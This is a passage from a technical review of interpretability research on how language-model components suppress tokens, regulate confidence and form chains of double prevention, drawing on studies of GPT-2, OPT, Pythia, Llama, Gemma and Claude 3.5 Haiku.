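Geva and colleagues wanted to know whether a token reaches first place because neurons raise it or because they lower its competitors. They ran 2,000 examples from Wikipedia through a 24-layer GPT-2 and examined the ten neurons in each layer that wrote the largest vectors. In some cases, an MLP moved the model's eventual answer into first place. In others, it knocked the leading token out of first place. The ten neurons had these effects on the token in question:

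| Case | Highest effect | Average effect | Lowest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The average effect on tokens that lost first place was close to zero, which suggests that other tokens overtook them. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs work mainly by promoting tokens.

The same figures also show a lot of suppression. Even when a token was rising to first place, the most negative of the ten neurons lowered its logit by 4.9 on average. The pattern changed in GPT-2's last two layers, where some of the strongest neurons pushed the leading token sharply down. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme effects to less than 2% of the neurons. Some of these raise the logits of rare tokens, and the team suggested that they pass the prediction along without changing its top candidates.

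Annotators interpreted each neuron by looking for patterns in the 30 tokens its weights promoted most, which made suppression harder to notice. A neuron that mainly suppresses a set of related tokens would probably have seemed meaningless.

### Neurons that write against the current word

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines which tokens' logits neurons lower, as well as which they raise, in OPT models. OPT is a family of open models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron's activation is never negative, so when the neuron is on, its output weights alone determine which logits it raises and which it lowers.

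In the first half of each network, they looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever came before them. They selected these token-detecting neurons in three steps:

1. They took neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. From each neuron's tokens, they kept those that switch it on at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. They kept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

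The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most of them respond to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

Voita and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's output weights by the vocabulary matrix. For over 80% of the token-detecting neurons, the output pointed away from the tokens that activate the neuron. One neuron in layer 10 responds to "school", raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers the score of "school" itself. A random vector would point away from a given token about half the time, so 80% is well above chance.

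Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons remove information about the current word as the model turns its representation of that word into a prediction of the next. Elhage and colleagues had guessed that some components clear the residual stream like this. However, Voita and colleagues base their argument on the weights, and did not ablate the neurons to see whether the current word then remained in the stream. The 80% also includes neurons that suppress their trigger words only slightly.

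A token-detecting neuron also has a different trigger from a copy-suppression head. Head 10.7 suppresses "love" when earlier components predict "love", while the "school" neuron suppresses "school" whenever the model processes that word, whether or not the model would otherwise repeat it.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, developed a way to find suppressing neurons from their weights alone. They projected each neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary, which gives one number per token, and examined the shape of the distribution. Two statistics do most of the work:

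```
skew     = average of (x − mean)³ / sd³
kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / sd⁴
```

Here x is the neuron's effect on one token and sd is the standard deviation across the vocabulary. For a bell curve, the skew is 0 and the kurtosis is 3. Kurtosis is high when the neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest, and skew shows whether those large effects are mostly positive or negative.

- Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew. They raise a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.
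- Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- Partition neurons have high variance. They raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower another, for example tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

Suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 350 of 50,000 tokens by 1 and leaves the others alone. Its effects across the vocabulary have a kurtosis of about 141 and a skew of about −12, so it stands out. A neuron that raises half the logits by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 has a kurtosis of 1 and a skew of 0, so partition neurons need a separate test.

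These statistics describe what a neuron would do if it were active, but they don't indicate when it is active. They also assume that activations are positive, which is nearly true in GPT-2 and Pythia, where activations can fall only slightly below zero. In models such as Llama, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron could then raise the logits of tokens that its weights seem to suppress.

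Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so it does not depend on GPT-2's tied embeddings.

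Individual neurons were much less consistent than this overall pattern. To see which ones recur, Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations on 100 million tokens and looked for the neuron in each of the other models that correlated best with each neuron. Some matches will be good by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5.

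Only about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1,253 of 98,304) passed the test for universality. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Training therefore seems to produce suppression in later layers reliably, but usually without a matching neuron in every model.

Suppression neurons were also active far more often when the next token was in the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years tends to be active just before a year, so it suppresses the correct token, as head 10.7 does in IOI.

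Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but uncertain. In their view, many imperfect neurons, some raising the probability of years and others lowering it, combine into a better estimate than any one of them alone. This would explain why the same model has both kinds of neuron for the same tokens. But the finding is only a correlation between a neuron's activity and the next token. It doesn't show that the neuron responds to the model's own prediction, which ablating the name movers did show for head 10.7.

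### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that make a model less confident without targeting specific tokens. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had unusually large output weights but almost no effect on any logit. Training penalizes large weights, so one would expect this neuron to be useful, and because it is in the last layer, it can affect only the output.

The final normalization explains this effect, because it divides the residual stream by σ before the unembedding. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, it changes no logit directly, but it increases σ, which moves all the logits closer together. In the example where "love" has a logit of 3 and "war" a logit of 2, doubling σ reduces the logits to 1.5 and 1, and the probability of "war" rises from 0.27 to 0.38. "Love" remains the top prediction because dividing every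 logit by the same number can't change their order.

These neurons make the model less certain, meaning that its predictions have higher entropy, so Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons. When they forced the neuron's activation higher, σ and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), had the reverse effect.

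In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits. They identified these directions by splitting the unembedding matrix into independent directions ordered by strength, which dropped almost to zero at around the 755th of 768. The matrix's shape doesn't obviously require this drop, since it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits.

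To confirm that the effect passes through normalization, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, once with σ free to change and once with σ frozen. For 100 random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, freezing σ removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

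Methods that hold σ fixed, including the usual way of splitting logits into contributions from each component, therefore show entropy neurons doing almost nothing. They can also be inaccurate for attention heads. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the effect of removing each head's output from the final sum and recomputing σ. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect.

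#### Hedging against confident mistakes

Stolfo and colleagues tested what the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378, contributes on ordinary text by preventing its activation from rising above its average. The model then did slightly better where it had been right and much worse where it had been confident and wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the resulting loss.

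Neuron 11.2378 is also active on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, limiting the neuron's activity during the repetition reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Disabling induction heads made the neuron less active, especially when three were disabled together. Two of those three, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the IOI circuit. Both 11.2378 and the copy-suppression heads therefore work against confident repetition, but a copy-suppression head lowers the repeated token's logit, while 11.2378 makes the whole prediction less certain.

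Not every entropy neuron has this effect. Limiting two others, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly increased the entropy on repeated text.

Stolfo and colleagues describe another type, the token frequency neuron, which raises or lowers each token's logit according to how common the token is. In Pythia-410M, neuron 23.417 lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to actual token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The neuron also makes the model less confident.

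#### Models without normalization

If entropy neurons work by changing σ, they should stop working in a model where σ is constant. Baroni and colleagues built such models by replacing GPT-2's normalization layers one at a time with division by a fixed number and retraining briefly after each replacement. The models still worked well, and for GPT-2 XL, the loss on a cleaned test set rose by only about 0.03.

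In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalization. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think this change is too large to come from the lost entropy neurons alone, since every layer must now process input vectors of varying length. Retraining without removing normalization also weakened the same neurons, so retraining itself accounts for some of the weakening.

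Entropy neurons don't obviously explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) picked the ten clearest entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and found that they were largely the same before and after post-training, with similar weights. It concluded that they cannot account for the difference in confidence. But this comparison covers only the neurons' output weights, and the same neurons could still change the model's confidence by being active more or less often after post-training.

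### Sharper or flatter predictions

Suppression neurons may also affect confidence, although each lowers the predictions for only a few tokens. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used Gurnee and colleagues' statistics to count these neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers of every model, where they outnumbered prediction neurons. In the Phi models, about 25% of the neurons in a layer were suppression neurons and nearly 15% were prediction neurons, several times the densities in GPT-2 and Pythia.

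Lad and colleagues call this last stage "residual sharpening", meaning that the model removes leftover alternatives and settles on an answer. But suppression can just as easily make a model less certain, depending on which token it lowers and by how much:

| Change to the logits | Probability of "love" | Probability of "war" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (3 and 2) | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| "War" lowered by 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Sharper |
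| "Love" lowered by 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Flatter |
| "Love" lowered by 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Sharper, with a new top token |

Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the model's prediction after each layer. In some Pythia models it increased in the last layers, which suggests that those layers reduce overconfidence. But they did not ablate the suppression neurons to see whether the entropy changed. Their evidence is that the neurons and the changes in entropy appear at similar depths, so other components in the same layers, including entropy neurons, could be responsible.

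They also tested whether groups of neurons hold more information than single ones. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to detect whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which supports the idea that these neurons are most informative when the token they oppose is a real possibility. Groups did better than any single neuron, and some beat the model's own accuracy. That comparison favors the classifiers, because they only had to answer yes or no while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

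### Layers that partly reverse the previous layer

The opposition between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in five of seven model families is much broader than the effect of any of these neurons, because it involves everything a layer's attention heads and MLP write at a token. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. If two vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

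The averages do not come from a few extreme cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarities form two groups, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count anything below −0.1 as a correction, and they compared this threshold with two kinds of chance:

- For two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The threshold is more than six standard deviations below that.
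- Real layers write mostly into 500 to 800 of those dimensions, which makes large similarities more likely. Pairing one layer's output with the next layer's output at a different token takes account of this. The average was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, so the threshold is about three standard deviations below.

A typical correction of −0.2 is about six standard deviations below the second average. This rules out coincidence, but it does not show that one layer responds to the other, because both layers could be responding to the same earlier information.

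A scaling experiment by Patrawala and colleagues rules this out. As they scaled one layer's output from zero to twice its normal strength, the next layer's opposition to it grew almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the *same* direction as the missing vector, especially early in the network. They plotted only five random tokens for each layer, but the pattern held in every layer where corrections occur.

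The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. It appeared in the middle layers by the 21% mark, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. Two later OLMo models developed it too.

GPT-2 shows copy suppression but lacks this pattern, so the two are different. Suppression neurons do not explain the pattern either, because they are most common at the end of a network, while corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds. The Phi family also lacks the pattern, although Lad and colleagues found the highest densities of suppression neurons in earlier Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may have prevented the pattern in both GPT-2 and Phi, but two families are too few to establish this.

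Normalization alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Because a layer normalizes its input, what it writes can't depend on the length of the residual stream, so it might write too much and leave the next layer to trim the excess. But the pattern persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize in different places, and the next layer does not simply trim everything.

#### Proposing and rejecting

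Patrawala and colleagues found this selectivity by examining how the next layer responds to a small change in its input. For certain directions, the response is approximately the change multiplied by a number λ. If λ is −1, the next layer cancels the change, and if λ is 0.5, it increases the change by half. Among the 50 directions in which a layer's output was strongest, λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 when the next layer was correcting, and around 0 when it was not. Those 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the output's variance, so most of the output was not examined.

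They propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In their example, the model processes "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer writes features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next removes the wrong ones. They say they did not test this idea.

The selectivity fits the proposal, but it would also fit a model in which one layer writes temporary information that the next layer uses and then clears. The cancelled directions would then be information that had already been used, rather than wrong guesses. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find a feature that is right in one context and wrong in another, and check whether the next layer removes it only where it is wrong. The proposal also doesn't explain the timing. The first layer has its own attention heads, so it is unclear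 why the context needed to reject a candidate should so often arrive exactly one layer later.

Patrawala and colleagues also report that corrections in Llama 3.1 8B are more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on nearby text, than on words such as "sustainability". The number of corrections per token rises by about one for each additional 1,000 tokens of context.

However, some of the tokens with the most corrections are weak evidence for this. "Jul" appeared 100 times in 100 documents and had 14 corrections every time. It probably comes from a date line that the model's standard prompt places at the start of every conversation. Little text comes before that line, so a long context can't explain why its tokens rank so high.

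## Chains of prevention and double prevention

Lowering one token's score can help another token become the top prediction, and weakening a suppressor can raise the score it was lowering. Both resemble double prevention, in which an event stops something that would have stopped something else. The term comes from the philosophy of causation, where Miao and Vervoort and Nikolaev apply it to small diagrams of causes and effects. The language-model papers covered below discuss suppression, inhibition and self-repair instead, so calling their results double prevention is an interpretation, and it fits some of them better than others.

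A link in a chain is positive if more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and negative if it leads to less. The signs multiply along a path, so two negative links make a positive path. If the links are roughly linear, their strengths multiply too, and the total effect of one component on another is the sum of the effects along all the paths between them. A component can therefore raise a score along one path and lower it along another.

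### "Love" and "war"

In "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", and "war" becomes GPT-2 small's top prediction:

```
head 10.7 --(−)--> logit of "love" --(−)--> probability of "war"
```

McDougall and colleagues support the first link with an ablation, after which the model predicts "love" again, and with an analysis of what the head writes. The second link follows from the arithmetic of the softmax.

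The ablation alone does not show that the head helps "war" in this way. If 10.7 raised the logit of "war" directly, removing it could also put "love" back on top. The two cases differ in what happens to other words. Suppose that without the head, the logits of "love", "war" and "peace" are 3, 2 and 1, and that no other words matter:

| | "Love" | "War" | "Peace" | "War" divided by "peace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
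| Without the head | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Head lowers "love" by 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| Head raises "war" by 2 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 20.1 |

Lowering "love" raises the probability of every other word by the same factor, so the ratio of "war" to "peace" stays the same, whereas raising "war" changes it. In a real model, removing the head would shift the ratio a little in either case, because it also changes the final rescaling. When an ablation kept only what head 10.7 subtracts from the words it attends to, most of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. This favors the first explanation, that the head works by lowering a word.

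Miao calls the bodyguard shooting the assassin "connected" double prevention and the antidote in the poisoned cup "disconnected." The "love" chain is more like the antidote case. Earlier layers have already written "love" into the residual stream when head 10.7 runs, and the head adds an opposing vector without stopping them.

### Moving attention off the repeated name

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are closer to the bodyguard, because they act before the name movers have copied anything:

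```
S-inhibition heads --(−)--> name movers' attention to "John"
                   --(+)--> logit of "John" --(−)--> probability of "Mary"
```

Wang and colleagues looked for this influence in the name movers' queries. They had already found that the name movers' values copy the attended token, and reasoned that "Mary" comes too early in the prompt for its key to contain much information about the task. Patching the path from all four S-inhibition heads to these queries shifted the name movers' attention back toward the first "John", and patching the heads one at a time lowered the logit difference.

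This is better evidence of prevention than an ordinary ablation would give, because the intervention changed only what reached the name movers' queries. Anything the S-inhibition heads write directly to the logits kept its normal value, so the fall in the logit difference must have come through the name movers.

There is also a second path. Attention weights add up to one, so attention taken away from "John" goes to other positions, including "Mary":

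```
S-inhibition heads --(−)--> attention score of "John"
                   --(−)--> attention weight on "Mary" --(+)--> logit of "Mary"
```

A hypothetical name mover attends only to the two names and adds 4 to a name's logit when it gives that name all its attention. If both names have the same attention score, each gets a weight of 0.5 and an increase of 2. Lowering the score of "John" by 2 changes the weights to 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John", so the increases become 3.5 and 0.5. Half of the improvement in the logit difference comes from copying "John" less and half from copying "Mary" more. In the "love" chain, by contrast, the logit of "war" does not change.

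Raising the attention score of "Mary" by 2 would have produced the same weights, so attention weights can't show which of the two scores the S-inhibition heads change. The heads' output suggests that they mainly lower the score of "John", because it identifies the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues found that these two signals account for the whole average difference between the name movers' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

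The S-inhibition heads seem to work against any repeated name, including the correct one. On altered prompts in which an extra sentence repeats "Mary", they attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". However, Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand these prompts.

### Two suppressors in a row

Head 11.10 also performs copy suppression, one layer after 10.7. It cannot suppress what 10.7 has already removed from a prediction.

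A copier adds 4 to a token's logit. Suppressor A removes half of the logit it receives, and then suppressor B removes half of what is left:

| Components present | A writes | B writes | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, A and B | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Copier and B | | −2 | 2 |
| Copier and A | −2 | | 2 |
| Copier only | | | 4 |

A's direct effect on the token is −2. But A also halves what B receives, so B subtracts 1 instead of 2, and A's effect through B is +1. A's total effect is therefore −1. (These are the effects of having A in the model. Ablating A reverses all three signs.)

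If A removes a fraction a and B removes a fraction b, then

```
direct effect of A    = −4a
effect of A through B = +4ab
total effect of A     = −4a(1 − b)
```

As b approaches 1, A's total effect approaches zero, however much A writes. A strong second suppressor can hide the first one almost completely.

Removing one component at a time is misleading here. Removing either A or B alone raises the logit by 1, so they look equally important, although A writes twice as much as B. Removing both raises the logit by 3, rather than the 2 expected from adding the separate effects.

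In GPT-2 small, the path through the second head is

```
head 10.7 --(−)--> prediction of "love"
          --(+)--> suppression by head 11.10 --(−)--> logit of "love"
```

Two of these three links are negative, so the path as a whole raises "love". Head 10.7 lowers "love" directly, which is prevention, and also reduces 11.10's suppression of it, which is double prevention.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText by separately cutting each path that leaves head 10.7. If 10.7 keeps its direct effect on the logits but 11.10 no longer receives 10.7's output, the two heads together should suppress too much. In the example above, A would write −2, B would receive the full 4 and also write −2, and the final logit would be 0 instead of 1.

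They first mean-ablated all of head 10.7's indirect paths, keeping its direct path to the logits intact. They then repeated the experiment with the path from 10.7 to head 11.10 also intact. The loss rose roughly twice as much in the first experiment as in the second, so the path through 11.10 explains up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. This indirect effect is smaller than 10.7's direct effect.

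However, restoring the path to 11.10 made little difference to the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. McDougall and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. It may be because KL divergence counts changes in either direction, while improvements and damage can cancel in the average loss. The other indirect paths might change the predictions a lot but help about as often as they hurt, whereas too much suppression by 11.10 would mostly hurt. That would fit both the loss and KL results, but the experiment does not test it.

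The experiment also measured the model's predictions rather than the output of head 11.10, so it is indirect evidence that 11.10 suppressed more. Ahmad and colleagues later found that 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through 10.7, which supports the same link in IOI.

### When dependence does not pass along a chain

It is tempting to assume that if Z depends on Y, and Y depends on X, then Z must depend on X. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this is a fallacy, and that it can mislead people who study neural networks. The standard counterexample comes from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives:

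```
Duck    = Boulder
Survive = (not Boulder) or Duck
```

The hiker ducks only because the boulder is coming, and would not survive it without ducking. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Substituting the first equation into the second gives "(not Boulder) or Boulder", which is always true.

A copier that triggers its own suppressor has the same structure, with the copying as the boulder and the suppression as the ducking. Earlier layers copy "love", which makes head 10.7 attend to "love" and suppress it. The model then ranks "war" first only because of the suppression, but it would presumably also have ranked "war" first if nothing had copied "love".

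With logits, the dependence usually weakens instead of disappearing. In the example with A and B, the copier adds 4 to the token's logit, but its total effect is only 1. If the suppressors removed everything the copier added, its total effect would be zero. If they removed more than that, the copier would lower the logit of the token it copies. Multiplying the signs along the path from copier to suppressor to token correctly gives a negative effect for that path, but it doesn't determine the sign of the total effect.

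Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that dependence passes from X through Y to Z:

- For every value that Y can take, some value of X produces it.
- Y lies on every path from X to Z.

The copier fails the second condition because it also writes to the logits directly. Mueller expects most components to fail both. A typical neuron has many inputs, so no single one determines its value. The number of routes around the neuron also grows exponentially with the number of layers between X and Z. The whole residual stream after a given layer would satisfy the second condition, since everything passes through it, but it contains too much to be a useful explanation.

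It therefore helps to measure the middle of a chain as well as its end. Mueller shows this with a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis traced only effects on the model's output, so its circuit included this feature but nothing that led to it. Mueller instead traced effects on the feature's activation and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

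Another remedy is to hold the rest of the system fixed. Suppose that in the example with A and B, a rival word has a logit of 2.5. The rival wins because A and B have reduced the copied token's logit to 1. Removing either suppressor raises that logit only to 2, so the rival still wins, and neither A nor B seems to matter. Removing both raises it to 4, and the rival loses.

Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles such cases by letting other variables keep their actual values while the suspected cause changes. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) use it in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* to find which inputs caused a network's prediction. They explain that fixing the other variables keeps them from masking the change or compensating for it. If B stays at −1, removing A raises the token to 3 and the rival loses, so A is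 a cause of the rival's win. Removing B while A stays at −2 raises the token only to 2, so B is not a cause on its own. Vervoort and Nikolaev have a similar rule for their diagrams: when they switch an event off to see what depended on it, they keep in place whatever it was blocking on other paths.

### Known entities and "can't answer"

The fourth chain comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. It is small for a commercial model but much larger than the models discussed above. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and used it to graph which features influence which others on a given prompt.

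When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, it apologizes and says that it can't find a record of such a person. The graphs suggest this chain for Jordan:

```
"Michael Jordan" --(+)--> known-entity features
                 --(−)--> "can't answer" features --(−)--> an answer
```

The "can't answer" features get their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. On the Batkin prompt, other features promote the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. On the Jordan prompt, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, so the model answers.

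Training Haiku to be an assistant probably added this default. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball".

Their interventions changed features in both directions:

- Activating the known-answer and known-entity features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.
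- Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The Batkin result is the best evidence that the chain involves double prevention. The activated known-answer features contain no information about which sport Batkin plays, so they can't have supplied the answer. They seem to have removed an obstacle, which let the sport features produce a guess. The experiment does not rule out that the known-answer features also encourage answering in general.

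The same chain can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized the name, even though it lacked the relevant fact. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. This fits the pattern of double prevention, because removing an obstacle to answering does not make the answer correct.

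Some results fit this account less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku refuse on the Jordan prompt. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

The middle link, from known-entity features to "can't answer" features, is also harder to confirm than the change in the answer. The intervention method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so any change in features before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Only changes in later features can differ from them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the model's actual answers as the most important evidence. They also chose their examples from cases where the method succeeded, and estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight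 on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Similar experiments in open models

Other researchers have reproduced parts of this work in open-weight models. In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organizations report that many of the original findings have been recovered with the graph method in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, though the mechanisms there are often less interesting than those in Haiku. These results support the method in general more than they support the known-entity chain.

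Two later studies tested other examples from the Haiku paper. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that link a city to its state as a step toward naming the state's capital, and changed the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examined how models plan rhymes and reproduced the shape of the original result, but could not find the features that were supposed to produce it. It also notes that the Haiku paper gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess them.

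*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models admit ignorance, seems at first to contradict the Haiku account. It tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The score was the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer, minus the highest logit of any token that could begin a response such as "I don't know". Components that favored answering acted in earlier layers than those that favored abstaining. The later components were often too weak to outweigh the earlier ones, so the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

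These models seem to answer by default and correct toward abstention late, whereas Haiku declines by default. But the two accounts may be compatible. A component raises the score equally whether it promotes an answer or lowers "I don't know", so some of the components that Nguyen and colleagues count as favoring an answer could be acting like Haiku's known-entity features. They also measured whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which could contain features of both kinds. And many of their questions were unanswerable because a passage lacked the needed information, which has little to do with recognizing a name.

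The closest match to Haiku's chain in an open model comes from a different task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies Gemma3-27B. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's residual stream and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the model always said no. With one, it reported detecting something in 39.5% of trials. The proposed mechanism is

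```
injected vector --(+)--> evidence carriers --(−)--> gates --(−)--> "Yes"
```

The gates are features that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. The evidence carriers are features in earlier layers that respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates. As in Haiku, post-training seems to create the default, because the gates' activity pattern was much weaker in the base model.

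The researchers tested the links separately:

- Removing the evidence carriers for the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, which supports the first negative link.
- Resetting the top 200 gates to their values from runs without an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected vector was still there.
- Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials.
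- Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no meaningful effect on detection.

The third result shows that silencing the gates is partly sufficient even when there is nothing to detect. The fourth is evidence against direct promotion, at least by the features that seemed most likely to provide it.

Here too, evidence for each link does not show how much the end of the chain depends on its beginning. Removing the highest-ranked evidence carriers reduced detection only modestly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes this to there being hundreds of thousands of carriers, each of which contributes little.

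### Telling double prevention from direct promotion

A component that promotes an answer and a component that stops a blocker look the same in an ordinary ablation, because removing either one weakens the answer. Other interventions separate them:

| Intervention | Component promotes the answer | Component stops a blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the component | Answer weakens | Answer weakens |
| Ablate it, but hold the blocker at its normal, suppressed level | Answer weakens | No change |
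| Leave the component inactive and switch off the blocker | Component's contribution is still missing | Answer recovers |
| Activate the component where nothing else supports the answer | Answer appears | Answer does not appear |

The second row is the definition of a direct effect, with the blocker as the variable held fixed. Path patching of the S-inhibition heads addresses the same question in the opposite way, by changing only the route through the name movers and leaving the direct route unchanged. The third row corresponds to copying the gates' values in Gemma, and the fourth to the Batkin experiment, in which the model gave an uninformed answer.

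The "love" chain needs a different test because "war" is blocked by another token's logit, through competition in the final softmax. Ablating 10.7 while holding the logit of "love" fixed would show whether the head does anything else for "war". Comparing "war" with a third word would show the same thing without a second intervention. Measuring only the probability of "war" can't show whether the head helps "war" only by suppressing "love" or also in some other way.

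Many components probably do some of both, in which case it is useful to measure the size of each effect. For head 11.10, that would mean ablating head 10.7 twice, once with 11.10 free to respond and once with 11.10 held at its normal output. The difference between the two results is the part of 10.7's effect that passes through 11.10. It can be measured on the logit of the suppressed word instead of on the loss.

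In Haiku, the most informative experiment on the Jordan prompt would be to switch off the "can't answer" features and also inhibit the known-answer features. If the known-answer features only suppress the "can't answer" features, inhibiting them should then make no difference. If inhibiting them still made "Basketball" less likely, the known-answer features would also be supporting the answer by another route.

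## How circuit-finding methods treat negative components

Researchers who identify a circuit for a task claim that those components perform the task and the rest of the model can be removed. Negative components make this claim hard to check, because a circuit without them can match or even beat the whole model's score.

### Two circuits for the same task

Wang and colleagues checked their IOI circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it and comparing average logit differences. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, the measure is

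```
faithfulness gap = | F(M) − F(C) |
```

The published 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46 from the full model's logit difference of 3.56, or 13%. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, and two each of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. This circuit had no negative or backup heads, and its gap was only 0.1.

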